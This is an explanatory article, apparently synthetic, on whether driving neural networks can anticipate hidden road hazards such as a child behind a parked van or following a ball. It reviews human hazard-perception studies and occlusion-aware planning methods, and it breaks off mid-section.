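# Can neural networks learn to anticipate hidden road hazards as human drivers do?

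## What it means to infer a hidden hazard

Drivers often respond to people they cannot see. They slow down as they approach a van parked at the kerb because a pedestrian may step out from behind it, and when a ball rolls into the road, they expect a child to run after it. In both cases the danger is a hidden hazard, a road user whom the driver cannot currently see and who may enter the vehicle's path. The van is an occluder, an object that blocks the view of another, and researchers call the blocking occlusion. The ball is a clue, a visible sign that a hidden hazard is more likely.

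Self-driving cars face the same situations, and better sensors do not eliminate them. *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, a commentary by the consultancy Guidehouse Insights, points out that cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) all work only along a line of sight. Any caution about the space behind the van has to come from the software. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Whether such a network can learn to do what the driver does depends a good deal on what we think the driver is doing.

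### How the ball became a test of machines

*Self-driving cars*, a white paper released in August 2012 by the Center for Automotive Research, a US institute, and the accounting firm KPMG, argues that people combine memories with what they see, so a ball on the road might make them expect a child. It adds that "Artificial intelligence cannot yet provide that level of inferential thinking" (reprinted in Connector Supplier's *Convergence in Self-Driving Vehicles*). The white paper draws on more than 25 interviews, including one with Christian Schumacher of the parts maker Continental, who said the algorithms would have to replace "over 16 years of human learning".

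The proposed remedy was for cars to broadcast their movements to one another by radio, so that they would need less artificial intelligence. This would not help in the example, because a child chasing a ball carries no transmitter. KPMG's *自動運転車* (2016), the Japanese edition of the white paper, lists pedestrians and cyclists among those the radio standard did not yet cover. KPMG's *I see. I think. I drive. I learn* (2017) called deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "essential for automakers".

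Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the ball as an example of common sense in an essay published in the magazine Aeon in 2019 and republished by The Next Web as *Snowmen can't walk* (2021). She argued that a driver who sees the ball and thinks of a child or a dog is drawing on broad knowledge of the world, which lets people act sensibly in situations outside their past experience. She thought more training data or more rules would probably not supply this knowledge. Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019) gave the similar example of an ice-cream truck, which attracts children whom the driver may not yet see. Mitchell also counted object permanence, the ability to keep representing an object after it goes out of sight, as part of common sense, and wrote that it begins to develop in babies at two to five months.

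The Economist's *Is a self-driving car smarter than a seven-month-old?* (2021) then took up object permanence by itself. It claimed that, for a self-driving car, a bicycle that disappears for a moment behind a passing van "has ceased to exist". Örebro University's *New AI method makes self-driving vehicles better drivers* announced the underlying research in almost the same words. The claim was probably too sweeping even then, because one input to the researchers' own method was a prediction of where each tracked object would go next. The more lasting problem is that the same complaint, a lack of common sense, now covered both failing to anticipate a child nobody had seen and losing track of a cyclist who had been in plain view a second earlier.

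### Remembering, expecting and inferring

Handling the hidden cyclist requires remembering someone already seen. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) works through a case in which a car in front signals a right turn while a cyclist ahead of it and to its right rides straight on. The car turns and hides the cyclist, who reappears after a while. Software that handles this well has to assume by default that the cyclist still exists, estimate her position, and treat the person who emerges as the same person. Suchan and colleagues do this with hand-written logic on top of neural networks. The networks detect objects in each video frame, and the program matches these detections against its predicted tracks. When a track has no match, the program looks for an event that would explain the gap, such as the object going behind another one or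 the detector missing it. The Economist put the gain over existing software at about 5% on standard tests.

Guidehouse Insights saw this weakness in a crash in October 2023, when a human driver struck a pedestrian and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over and dragged her. In this one analyst's interpretation of details from the investigation, the robotaxi's software lost track of her once she was out of sight.

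The parked van is a different problem because the driver has seen nobody, so even a perfect record of past sightings can't show whether someone is behind it. The driver instead uses the layout of the scene: the van is tall enough to hide an adult, and it has a pavement behind it and a gap someone could walk through. Most such gaps are empty, and a car that treated every one as occupied would hardly move, so the useful output is the probability that someone is there.

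A clue changes that probability. Write *H* for the event that a hidden person is about to enter the road, *L* for the layout and *C* for the clue. Expecting someone from the layout amounts to estimating the odds of *H* given *L*. Inferring someone from a clue amounts to updating those odds:

odds(*H* | *L*, *C*) = odds(*H* | *L*) × P(*C* | *H*, *L*) / P(*C* | not *H*, *L*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone steps out of a gap like this once in a thousand passes, and that a ball rolls out 500 times as often when someone is about to follow as when nobody is. The ball then raises the probability from one in a thousand to about one in three. The hard part is estimating the ratio, 500 in this example, because balls, ice-cream trucks and cars that brake for no visible reason share few visual features, and connecting each of them to a person in the road requires knowing why people do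 things.

When applied to a machine here, "remembering", "expecting" and "inferring" mean that the past sighting, the layout or the clue, respectively, changes the output in the right way. These terms imply nothing about experience.

### How driving networks learn, and how researchers test them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. During training, examples called training data are run through the chain, and the numbers are adjusted slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. Scientific American reported that people at Continental went through recordings from millions of kilometres of driving and marked the pedestrians and vehicles. Software trained on those marks then produced more labels, which developers checked. These labels describe what the sensors detected, so by themselves they contain little information about people the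 sensors missed.

A modular driving system has separately built parts. Perception lists the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. If perception lists only detected objects, a person hidden behind a van is left out unless an engineer has provided a way to add possible people. Developers train an end-to-end driving system as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path or into steering and braking, and it needs no such list. It could in principle slow beside vans without containing anything an outsider would recognise as a possible pedestrian, which also makes it harder to find out why it slowed.

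Some newer systems build on a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that answers questions about images. Developers turn a VLM into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by extending it to also output driving plans or controls. They hope that knowledge about balls and children, which is common in text, will carry over to driving.

There are two main ways to train a network to drive. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the actions of a demonstrator. The demonstrator may be a human or, in a simulator, a "privileged expert", which is a program with access to facts that the network's sensors cannot supply, such as the position of the pedestrian behind the van. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and is trained to increase the numerical reward it receives. The Economist describes a DeepMind program that learned the video game Breakout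 very well by playing it, but played very badly when other researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels. The altered game was out-of-distribution, meaning that it differed from the training data in a way that mattered to the task. A street can be out-of-distribution too, and much of the dispute over whether learning is enough concerns how well a network can still anticipate hazards there.

An open-loop test scores a network's plans against a fixed recording. If the plan is to slow down, the recording still continues at the original driver's speed, so the test doesn't show what slowing down would have changed. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, the network's actions determine what it sees next. This difference matters more for hidden hazards than for most driving tasks, because slowing or moving out from the kerb changes when the space behind a parked van comes into view.

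### Recognising, stating and acting

In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, John Adams quotes the 2012 sentence and considers it already out of date. He writes that programming a car to anticipate the child is the easy part and programming the response is the tricky part. Anticipating the child and responding are separate achievements, whichever is easier.

Anticipatory slowing, which begins before a hazard is visible, matters because there may be little time to brake once the hazard appears. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. If a child steps out 14 metres ahead, the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if speed and path do not change) is one second. Reactive braking, which begins after the child becomes visible, has to fit into that second.

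*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) builds the separation into a system called PR-Reasoner. It takes five frames from a car's camera together with a written prompt, and its output is a chain of five parts:

*C* = (*s*, *p*, *r*, *a*₁, *a*₂)

Here *s* is a description of the scene, *p* is the visible precursor (the clue), *r* is the risk that is not yet visible, *a*₁ is a suggestion in words about how to drive, and *a*₂ is a coarse command that an automated driving system can use. Errors can occur at any of these steps.

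A model can fail at the first step, which is registering the clue. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tests whether models that take video can anticipate danger from early signs. In one clip, a car slips on snow and drifts out of control, but Google's Gemini described an ordinary intersection with working traffic lights and a yellow taxi. In another, a car drives the wrong way into the driver's lane, and Gemini described an empty underground car park. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But they show why a wrong answer about a hazard is weak evidence of poor inference, since the model may never have registered the clue.

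A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to how the car moves. *MindDriver* (2026) reproduces an example of machine reasoning, marked as flawed, in which the traffic light is red and the conclusion is "maintain current speed". In the corrected version, the car remains stopped. If the car was already stationary, following the flawed conclusion would also have kept it stopped.

Two systems can both respond to a scene but differ in how strongly. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) compares two that retrieve written driving rules and pass them to a vision-language model (VLM), which chooses an action. In one scene, the front camera shows a vehicle braking suddenly, and a view from above shows a pedestrian whom the car cannot see. One system retrieved a rule that unexplained braking may mean an unseen object is crossing in front, and chose to brake hard. The other retrieved rules about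 pedestrians directly in front of the car, although the camera showed none there, and chose to slow gently. The second car would have slowed, but for the wrong reason and perhaps by too little. This single scene was picked to illustrate the first system's strength, and the rule that system retrieved already stated the inference.

Suppose a car drives at 40 km/h towards a delivery van parked at the kerb. A cyclist leaves a driveway, passes behind the van and heads for the road. The software keeps tracking her while she is hidden and slows the car before she emerges, which shows that it can remember a road user it has already detected. On a second run there is no cyclist, and the car holds its speed past the van because the software has no track to respond to. On a third run a ball rolls out from behind the van. The detector correctly labels it a ball, the planner correctly determines that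 a ball cannot damage the car, and the car stays at 40 km/h. A VLM added to the system predicts, when prompted, that a child may follow the ball, but the car still does not slow unless something passes that prediction to the planner.

Conversely, a car that brakes for every small object would slow for the ball without inferring anything about children. To detect this, researchers need a paired control, a copy of the scene that is identical except that it lacks the hazard or change under study. If the car slows just as much for a crumpled paper bag, it was not using the ball as a clue that a child might be nearby.

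### What "as human drivers do" could require

The phrase "as human drivers do" has at least three readings. It could mean that the car behaves the same way, slowing where a good driver would and by about as much. It could mean that the car is as reliable, failing no more often than people do across the whole range of streets and weather. Or it could mean that the car reasons the same way, slowing because a child might be hidden from view, even when the clue is one it has never encountered.

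Human drivers may not be the right standard for reliability. The Japanese edition of KPMG's white paper cites John Maddox, then a senior official at the US road safety regulator, who said in 2012 that the aim was a car that does not crash, because human drivers are clearly not safe. How well people anticipate hidden hazards is an empirical question.

Reasoning matters even if the car slows when it should, mainly because it affects what the car does in new situations. Two networks can behave identically on familiar streets, one because vans hide people and the other because vans tend to stand in narrow streets where the demonstrators drove slowly anyway. The two will behave differently when a van stands on a wide road. Mitchell had a similar worry about a US defence research programme that planned to test software with experiments designed for infants, because a program trained to pass those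 tests might have none of the general ability that lets a baby pass them. Bhatt adds the practical reason that explicit reasoning lets engineers find out why a car braked, and regulators and insurers could use that explanation. A VLM can also give a reason when asked, but its text may have had no part in producing the plan.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different readings:

| Kind of evidence | What it can address | What it leaves open |
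|---|---|---|
| Studies of human drivers | The standard for behaviour and reliability, and partly how people reason | Anything about networks |
| Calculation | How much slowing a hidden area calls for | Whether any driver or network slows that much |
| Arguments about learning | Which behaviour and reasoning a training method could produce | How often it does so |
| Laboratory tests of object permanence | One component of reasoning, remembering | Expecting unseen people, and driving |
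| Recorded traffic | Whether a network can locate or predict hidden road users | What the car would do about them |
| Question answering | Recognising and stating a hazard | Acting on it |
| Simulated and track driving | Behaviour and, with paired controls, some of the reasoning behind it | Reliability beyond the staged scenes |
| The record on public roads | Reliability, if the distance driven is large enough | Usually, why the car slowed or failed to |

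Reasoning is the hardest of the three to establish because no single test can show it directly. The strongest evidence would be a car that, in a closed-loop test, slows for a clue absent from its training data but not for a paired control.

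## How well human drivers anticipate hidden hazards

Experienced drivers anticipate hidden hazards better than new drivers do, but they still miss many. In the experiment closest to the example of the parked van, fewer than 10% of drivers in their first six months looked towards the spot where a pedestrian might have stepped out. The best group was drivers aged 60 to 75, of whom 57% looked there. Most of this research measures where drivers look, and there is much less evidence on whether they also slow down.

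### How researchers measure anticipation

The simplest method is a video test, which Britain has used in driver licensing since 2002. Candidates watch clips from a driver's viewpoint and respond as soon as they see a hazard they would have to brake or steer to avoid. Each clip has a scoring window just before the hazard fully develops. Responses inside the window earn one to five points, with more for earlier responses, and those outside it earn none.

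Crundall (2016), in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, quotes the official guidance, which uses a parked car as its example. Candidates score nothing for responding when they first see the car. They can score once its indicator starts to flash, because the driver may be about to pull out. This rule makes it harder to collect points by responding to everything, but it also gives no credit for being careful beside a parked car that shows no sign of moving.

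Crundall also thinks response times are hard to interpret. A slow response could mean that the candidate saw the hazard late, or saw it at once but didn't think it dangerous. In several studies, response times didn't distinguish novices from experienced drivers. His alternative is to stop the clip just before the hazard and ask what happens next. In an earlier version by Jackson, Chapman and Crundall, viewers had to name the source of the hazard, its location and what it would do. A full answer might be that a pedestrian on the left pavement is about to cross between two parked cars. The screen has to go black when the clip stops. If the last frame stays in view, the test no longer separates novices from experienced drivers, probably because everyone then has time to search it for clues.

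The second method is a driving simulator combined with an eye tracker, a head-worn device that records where the driver is looking. Researchers can put the same truck in front of the same crossing for every participant without endangering anyone. The third method is to put the eye tracker on someone driving on real streets, with an instructor in the passenger seat who has a second brake. This is more realistic, but the researchers can't guarantee that a truck will be standing by the crossing.

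Drivers probably anticipate hidden hazards less well on real roads than laboratory results suggest. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) points out that hazards appear far more often in laboratory studies than on real roads, and that participants are likely to be more alert than drivers on an ordinary trip.

### Looking past a parked truck

In *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age*, Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003) tested the parked-van problem almost directly. They put 72 drivers in a simulator at the University of Massachusetts, 24 in each of three groups: novices aged 16 or 17 in their first six months of driving, drivers aged 19 to 29, and drivers aged 60 to 75. Everyone sat in a real car facing three screens and followed a lead vehicle through 16 risky scenes. In one scene, a truck stood at the side of a suburban road just before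 a marked pedestrian crossing, hiding anyone crossing in front of it. The researchers recorded whether the driver looked near the truck's front left edge, where a pedestrian would first come into view.

The researchers never let the danger materialise in any scene, so no pedestrian ever stepped out. They worried that drivers who had seen it happen once would become unnaturally watchful. Where the danger was hidden, there was nobody to see, so the drivers' glances can only have come from an expectation.

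| What the driver needed to do | Novices, 16–17 | Ages 19–29 | Ages 60–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look past a truck parked before a crossing | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Look past a truck waiting to turn left, while driving straight on | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Look past an oncoming truck, while turning left | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| Look at a visible pedestrian at a junction | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |
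| Stop at the line before a crossing, where a hedge hid the pavement | 45.5% | 59.1% | 95.7% |

Every group looked at the visible pedestrian more often than at the edge of any truck, which suggests that the hidden hazards were harder. The groups were small, and the difference between novices and drivers aged 19 to 29 was not statistically reliable in any single scene, although it was in the same direction in every scene reported. On average across the first report's measures, the three groups showed they had recognised the risk 26%, 40% and 70% of the time. The fuller version, published in 2005, covered 14 scenes, and its totals were 35%, 50% and 66%, according to Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher's *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior*.

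The oldest drivers looked for hidden hazards the most, but they are not the safest. Pradhan and colleagues note that their death rate was almost the same as that of drivers aged 20 to 25, who looked much less. They suggest that the extra looking compensates for declining eyesight and slower reactions. If so, younger drivers may need to look less, and we can't use the best group's score to determine how much looking is required.

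### Clues that experienced drivers use

Experienced drivers beat novices in all three of Crundall's experiments with the "what happens next?" test. The test separated the groups better when the clue was less obvious. This fits an earlier result that Crundall describes, in which experienced drivers were more likely to look at the places that held clues before any hazard had developed, and then looked at the hazard sooner. Kahana-Levy and colleagues (2019) similarly conclude from several studies that experienced drivers anticipate a hazard much sooner than young, inexperienced ones when the link between clue and hazard is indirect, as with a pedestrian obscured by a parked car.

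Anticipating a hazard involves predicting what will happen as well as noticing that something is wrong. *An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences in the…* describes a test in which drivers first judged whether a clip contained a hazard, then chose among four ways the situation might develop. Novices chose badly even when they had correctly said that there was a hazard, so they could apparently tell that a street was dangerous without knowing what was about to happen.

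A viewer could also do well on a test made up entirely of hazards by judging every clip dangerous. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* reports a test, taken by 143 people, that mixed hazardous clips with "quasi-hazardous" ones, in which the driver can safely continue at the same speed. By including both, researchers can separate the ability to tell the two kinds apart from a general readiness to call things dangerous. The harmless clips serve roughly the same purpose as paired controls in a test of a machine.

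Borowsky and Oron-Gilad, whose work Crundall summarises, compared people's responses while watching hazards with the ratings and categories they gave afterwards. The likelihood of a collision affected their responses at the time, but its severity affected only the later ratings and categories. This is a problem for hidden pedestrians, because a collision with one is very unlikely on any single pass, and the main reason to slow down is how severe it would be.

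### What an hour of training changes

Comparing age groups can't show what causes the difference, because older drivers differ from teenagers in more than experience. Training trials assign novices at random, so they give better evidence. The most studied programme is Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), which the Massachusetts group developed for an ordinary computer. In an early version, learners saw a street from above and dragged yellow ovals onto areas that might hide a threat and red circles onto areas a driver should keep watching. In a later version, learners saw photographs from the driver's seat for three seconds each and clicked wherever they would look. Those who missed the critical place saw a plan of the street with an explanation of what was hidden there, and then tried again.

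Pradhan and colleagues compared 11 trained and 11 untrained novice drivers in the simulator. The trained drivers looked at the risky areas 53.2% of the time, and the untrained drivers 29.6%. To check whether training had simply taught them to look around more, the researchers also counted glances to the right on stretches of road with no particular reason to look right. The trained drivers looked right 57.4% of the time in the risky scenes and 24.7% on the ordinary stretches, compared with 37.1% and 18.2% for the untrained drivers. Both groups were therefore responding to the scene. The trained group's increase was about 14 percentage points larger, but with so few drivers that difference could easily be due to chance.

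In *Long-Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers*, Taylor, Masserang and colleagues tested hazard anticipation on public roads. They followed 28 teenagers who had held a licence for about a month, of whom 15 had received RAPT and 13 a placebo lesson on road signs. The teenagers and 15 experienced drivers aged 26 to 55 drove the same 13-mile route in Massachusetts while wearing an eye tracker. The trained teenagers looked where they should in 65.8% of cases, compared with 47.3% for the placebo group and 81.6% for the experienced drivers. About 40 minutes of training closed roughly half of the gap between the placebo group and the experienced drivers. When the teenagers were retested about eight months later, the trained group scored 61.9% and the placebo group 37.7%.

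Six of the 11 situations on the route were of types that the training had not covered, though the same principles applied. The trained group's advantage was 16 percentage points in these situations and 24 in the familiar types, so about two-thirds of the benefit carried over. But the unfamiliar situations were only moderately different, since they still involved someone emerging from behind an obstruction or a vehicle ahead becoming a threat. After practising with trucks, learning to check behind a hedge is easier than learning that a ball rolling into the road may be followed by a child.

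A larger trial found that training also helped people who could already drive. *Evaluation of an Updated Version of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Korbelak and colleagues, 2017) gave either the training or a placebo to 103 novices and 102 drivers with at least a year's experience. On a short road drive, trained drivers looked at an average of 19.0 critical targets and the others at 15.3, with similar gains for novices and experienced drivers. Some participants described aloud what they saw and thought as they drove, but the training made no difference to how often they used words such as "pedestrian" and "crosswalk". Because the training changed where people looked but not those word counts, a driver's commentary may not fully record what the driver anticipates.

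The training may be less durable than Taylor's result suggests. In the 2017 trial, scores on the computer test fell within a month but stayed above both their starting level and the placebo group's scores. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) reports that a hazard-perception course raised average test scores from 40% to 63%, and that participants still had the skill 65 days later.

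### From looking to slowing

There is little evidence on whether drivers slow down beside something that blocks their view. The Massachusetts simulator recorded the car's speed 60 times a second, but Pradhan and colleagues focused on where drivers looked and whether they stopped at lines. They cite one braking result, from an evaluation of an earlier computer course by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. In a scene where a truck waiting to turn left could have hidden a turning car, none of the untrained young drivers braked, and only 30% of the trained ones did.

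Drivers who look at a hazard early may still be slow to respond to it. In a German study by Huestegge and colleagues, which Thomas and colleagues describe, novice and experienced drivers first looked at a potential hazard equally soon, but the experienced drivers were quicker to press the key that stood for braking.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar split within the same people. At the University of Leeds, 48 regular drivers drove a simulated urban street with a 30 mph limit, where pedestrians walked out of side alleys towards the road. The pedestrians were visible rather than hidden, but drivers could still act before anyone stepped into the road. On average, drivers braked or steered about 0.6 seconds before a pedestrian began crossing from the left, but at about the moment one began crossing from the right.

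In other drives, the car held its own lane and speed, and the participant only had to supervise it and take over if necessary. Participants then acted about 0.4 seconds after the left-hand pedestrian had started to cross, nearly one second later than when they drove manually. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres in that time. The researchers found no difference between the two kinds of driving in how soon people first looked at this pedestrian, so the delay arose between looking and acting.

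For each pedestrian who crossed, there was a matching one who stopped half a metre short of the road. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that a typical participant driving manually in daylight reacted to the pedestrians who stopped about half the time. Some of those reactions may have been ordinary lane-keeping, because any steering movement of more than two degrees counted as a reaction. Reactions to the left-hand pedestrian who stopped became less common as the drives went on. The other two harmless events showed no such decline, so this one may be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if people learn to ignore a danger that repeatedly turns out to be harmless.

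### Whether better anticipation prevents crashes

Police reports suggest that poor anticipation and poor choice of speed both contribute to young drivers' crashes. McKnight and McKnight reviewed 2,000 reports of crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19, and Pradhan and colleagues summarise the results. Failures to search ahead, to the side or behind contributed to about 43% of the crashes, and driving too fast for the conditions contributed to 21%. Speeds above 70 mph were involved in only about 1%, so drivers who went too fast for the conditions were usually travelling at moderate speeds. However, the reviewers inferred these failures from written reports, and the categories cover far more than hidden pedestrians.

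A review, *Identifying Interactive Factors That May Increase Crash Risk*, cites research in which failing a hazard-perception test was associated with twice the crash risk. People who fail may differ from those who pass in other ways that affect their risk, so this does not show that poor hazard perception causes crashes. Trials of training could show whether it does, but the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a review in which training improved young drivers' skills in every study, but no study had counted crashes.

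NHTSA then paid for a trial that measured crashes. For *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (2016), Thomas, Rilea and colleagues recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at six California licensing offices, just after they had passed their road test. Each office gave everyone RAPT one week and only the programme's initial test the next. Over the following year, the researchers found no overall effect on crashes. Trained young men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained young men, a statistically significant difference. Trained young women had 10.7% more than untrained young women, but this difference was not significant.

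The researchers had planned to compare the sexes, which makes the result for men more credible than a pattern found by searching the data afterwards. But they had no firm explanation for it, and drivers' scores on the RAPT test showed no relationship to their crashes. The trial also could not show whether RAPT protects pedestrians who step out from behind vehicles. There were no fatal crashes and too few injuries to analyse separately, so the totals mostly count crashes that damaged cars without injuring anyone.

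### Is it common sense?

In Melanie Mitchell's argument, a driver who expects a child to follow a ball is using common sense. The novices' results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that knowing the relevant facts is enough to anticipate the hazard. Nine in ten failed to look, although a 16-year-old surely knows that people use crossings and that a truck can block a driver's view. Pradhan and colleagues didn't report asking the novices what they knew about pedestrians.

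In the California trial, new drivers missed most of the critical areas even though they had no car to handle. They sat at a computer, looked at photographs and clicked on the places where they would look while driving. On average they found about two of the nine critical areas before training and almost seven after it. The unfamiliar task may have lowered the first scores, but inattention caused by driving can't explain them. This is evidence against a possibility that Pradhan and colleagues considered, that new drivers miss hazards because they are too busy handling the car.

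Taylor and colleagues conclude that novices mean well but lack the necessary knowledge. They reject the possibility that teenagers know where to look and don't bother, because a single short RAPT lesson still affected where the drivers looked eight months later. I think a more modest reading is more likely to be roughly right, in which the novices already knew the general facts and RAPT gave them the habit of applying those facts to a particular hedge or truck.

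Practice evidently builds some of that habit, since experienced drivers looked correctly far more often than new ones. But it works slowly, and the untrained teenagers in Taylor's study scored no better after about eight months of ordinary driving than at the start. Ordinary driving may teach the habit poorly because most trucks have nobody hidden in front of them, so a driver who never checks usually comes to no harm. *HazAPP* (2026), the protocol for a trial that has yet to report results, is based on the view that somebody has to point hazards out. It gives parents examples of how to talk to a learner about hazards before or after encountering them on the road.

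None of the scenes these studies describe includes a ball. The experiments did not test whether an ordinary driver who sees one will expect a child and slow down in time, though this is plausible.

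## How much caution a hidden area calls for

The safe speed for passing a parked van depends on how far ahead a person could appear, how likely that is, and how much harm a collision would do. The distance by itself sets an upper limit on speed, whether a person or a computer is driving.

### The distance needed to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when a pedestrian appears in its path at distance *d*. During the reaction time *t* the car doesn't slow down, so it covers a distance of *v*·*t*. It then brakes with constant deceleration *a*. Its speed falls steadily to zero over *v*/*a* seconds at an average of *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The car stops in time if

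*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Suppose a pedestrian is 14 metres ahead, the reaction time is 1 second and the car brakes hard at 8 m/s². At 20 mph (8.9 m/s), the car covers 8.9 metres before it brakes and 5.0 metres while braking, so it just stops in time. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), it covers 13.4 metres before it brakes, which leaves only 0.6 metres for braking, and it hits the pedestrian at about 29 mph.

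Solving for *v* gives the highest speed from which the car can stop:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | Highest speed with a 1-second reaction | Highest speed with a 0.2-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 20 mph | 30 mph |
| 7 m | 12 mph | 20 mph |
| 2 m | 4 mph | 10 mph |

Software that reacted in 0.2 seconds would therefore need to slow down less in anticipation than a person, but it would still need to slow down somewhat. The formula can call for too much caution when a pedestrian has to walk a metre or two to reach the car's path, which gives the car more time, and too little when the road is wet, which reduces *a*.

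### Weighing delay against harm

A driver who could always stop for anyone would spend a lot of time slowing down for empty gaps. To decide how much slowing is worthwhile, we can compare the time it costs with the harm it prevents. Suppose the hidden area runs beside 40 metres of road, and let *p* be the probability that someone steps out too close for braking to help. Let *h* be the harm of hitting that person at 30 mph, measured in seconds of delay that would be equally bad, and assume that harm rises with the fourth power of speed. The expected cost of passing at *v* mph is then

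cost = time to cover 40 m + *p* × *h* × (*v*/30)⁴

These figures are invented. Let *h* be 10 million seconds, or about four months, and let *p* be one in ten million. *p* is far lower than the one in a thousand used earlier for anyone stepping out, because most people look first or step out when the car is further away. As before, a ball rolling into the road multiplies the odds by 500.

| Speed | Time to cover 40 m | Cost without a ball | Cost with a ball |
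|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 3.0 s | 4.0 s | 503 s |
| 20 mph | 4.5 s | 4.7 s | 103 s |
| 10 mph | 8.9 s | 9.0 s | 15 s |
| 5 mph | 17.9 s | 17.9 s | 18 s |

Of these four speeds, 30 mph is best without the ball and 10 mph is best with it. If any speed is allowed, the best are about 28 and 8 mph. A driver who ignores the ball and stays at 30 mph incurs more than 30 times the lowest cost in the table.

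The best speed is proportional to *p* to the power of −1/5, so it changes slowly with *p*. If a driver's estimate of *p* is ten times too low, the chosen speed is only about 1.6 times too high. A driving system in this example would not need a precise probability, but its estimate would have to rise by a factor of hundreds when a ball appears. The best speed depends on *h* in the same way. If we count the harm as ten times greater, the best speeds fall to about 18 mph without the ball and 5 mph with it.

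### Planning for the worst case

Some planners leave probability out. They assume that someone could be anywhere the sensors can't see, and they compute everywhere that person could go next, which researchers call a reachable set. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues do this on a map divided into small cells:

1. People decide in advance where each type of road user could be. Vehicles stay in lanes, for example, and pedestrians start from chosen areas.
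2. At the start, the program marks every cell in those areas as possibly occupied unless the sensors have confirmed that it is empty.
3. At each time step, it expands the marked region by the furthest that a hidden road user could have moved.
4. It then removes every cell that the sensors can now see is empty.
5. To look ahead, it repeats the expansion for ten steps of 0.4 seconds without removing anything.

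The program repeats steps 3 and 4 as the car moves to keep track of which hidden areas could still contain someone. Suppose the sensors have shown that a whole pavement is empty, and then a bus blocks the view. A pedestrian could be behind the bus only if there has been enough time to walk there from an area that was already hidden. A planner without this memory would have to treat the whole area behind the bus as possibly occupied.

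Van der Ploeg and colleagues give each marked cell a penalty that fades with distance, called a risk field, rather than forbidding the car from entering the cell. The planner looks for a path that keeps this penalty low while still making progress. They set the peak penalty at 110 for a possible hidden road user and 1,300 for a visible object, so the car can still pass a hidden area when doing so gains enough progress.

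They compared this planner with one that ignored hidden road users, in three simulated scenes. In one, a pedestrian walked out from between parked cars. The car using this planner had already cut its speed by 65% when it detected her 6.5 metres away, and it then stopped to let her cross. The other car was still at its original speed when it detected her 5 metres away, and it steered around her with 0.3 metres to spare. That car crashed only in a different scene, where a lorry hid a motorcycle until it was 1.6 metres away.

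These tests were easy in some respects. The researchers limited the cars to 5 m/s (about 11 mph). At that speed, with a braking limit of 5 m/s² and one 0.4-second time step to react, a car can stop in 4.5 metres, so even the planner that ignored hidden people had room to stop for the pedestrian. She also walked at exactly 0.84 m/s, the maximum speed the first planner assumed for pedestrians. A child running after a ball would have left the reachable set almost at once.

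Remembering earlier views of a scene seems to rule out only a modest share of the road users that could be hidden in it. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026), Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri place imagined road users in the hidden parts of eight recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They trace each one back in time and discard any that would have been in plain view, left the permitted parts of the map or moved in an impossible way. Checking 20 past frames rather than one removed about 18% of the imagined road users.

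Tan and colleagues then searched the same scenes for the most dangerous hidden vehicle, while letting the car respond to it. In six scenes, they found a vehicle that would have hit the car if the car had kept to its planned path, but the car could have avoided it. In the other two, they found no vehicle that would cause a collision while obeying traffic rules. But their program used the hidden vehicle's whole path to choose the car's response. A real car would have to react as the vehicle emerged, so this probably makes avoidance look easier than it is.

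### Planning with probabilities

Other planners estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden. Many treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of choosing actions when part of the situation can't be observed. It specifies the possible situations, how actions change them, what the sensors would detect in each, and how good or bad each outcome is. The planner assigns a probability to every possible situation, updates these probabilities with each new sensor reading, and chooses the action with the best expected result.

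*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes such a planner for a single pedestrian behind a single large vehicle. It uses active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which actions score well if they lead to preferred outcomes or are expected to provide useful information. The program starts with 100 imagined versions of the scene, some with a pedestrian and some without. When new sensor readings arrive, it moves each version forward in time and gives more weight to those that fit the readings. It then tests 100 candidate sequences of steering, accelerating and braking across these versions, performs the first action of the resulting plan and repeats the process. Because a better view scores well, the car also moves sideways to see around the obstruction.

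An imagined pedestrian soon walks into view, and when no real one appears, the program lowers its estimate of the chance that someone is hidden there. In a demonstration, this estimate fell to zero while the area was still hidden, and the car sped up and hit a real pedestrian. Chen and colleagues prevent this by returning each imagined pedestrian to its starting point as long as that point remains out of sight. They also make 30% of the imagined pedestrians do something unexpected, such as rushing forward or freezing.

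They ran 600 simulated trials per method, covering five kinds of pedestrian behaviour:

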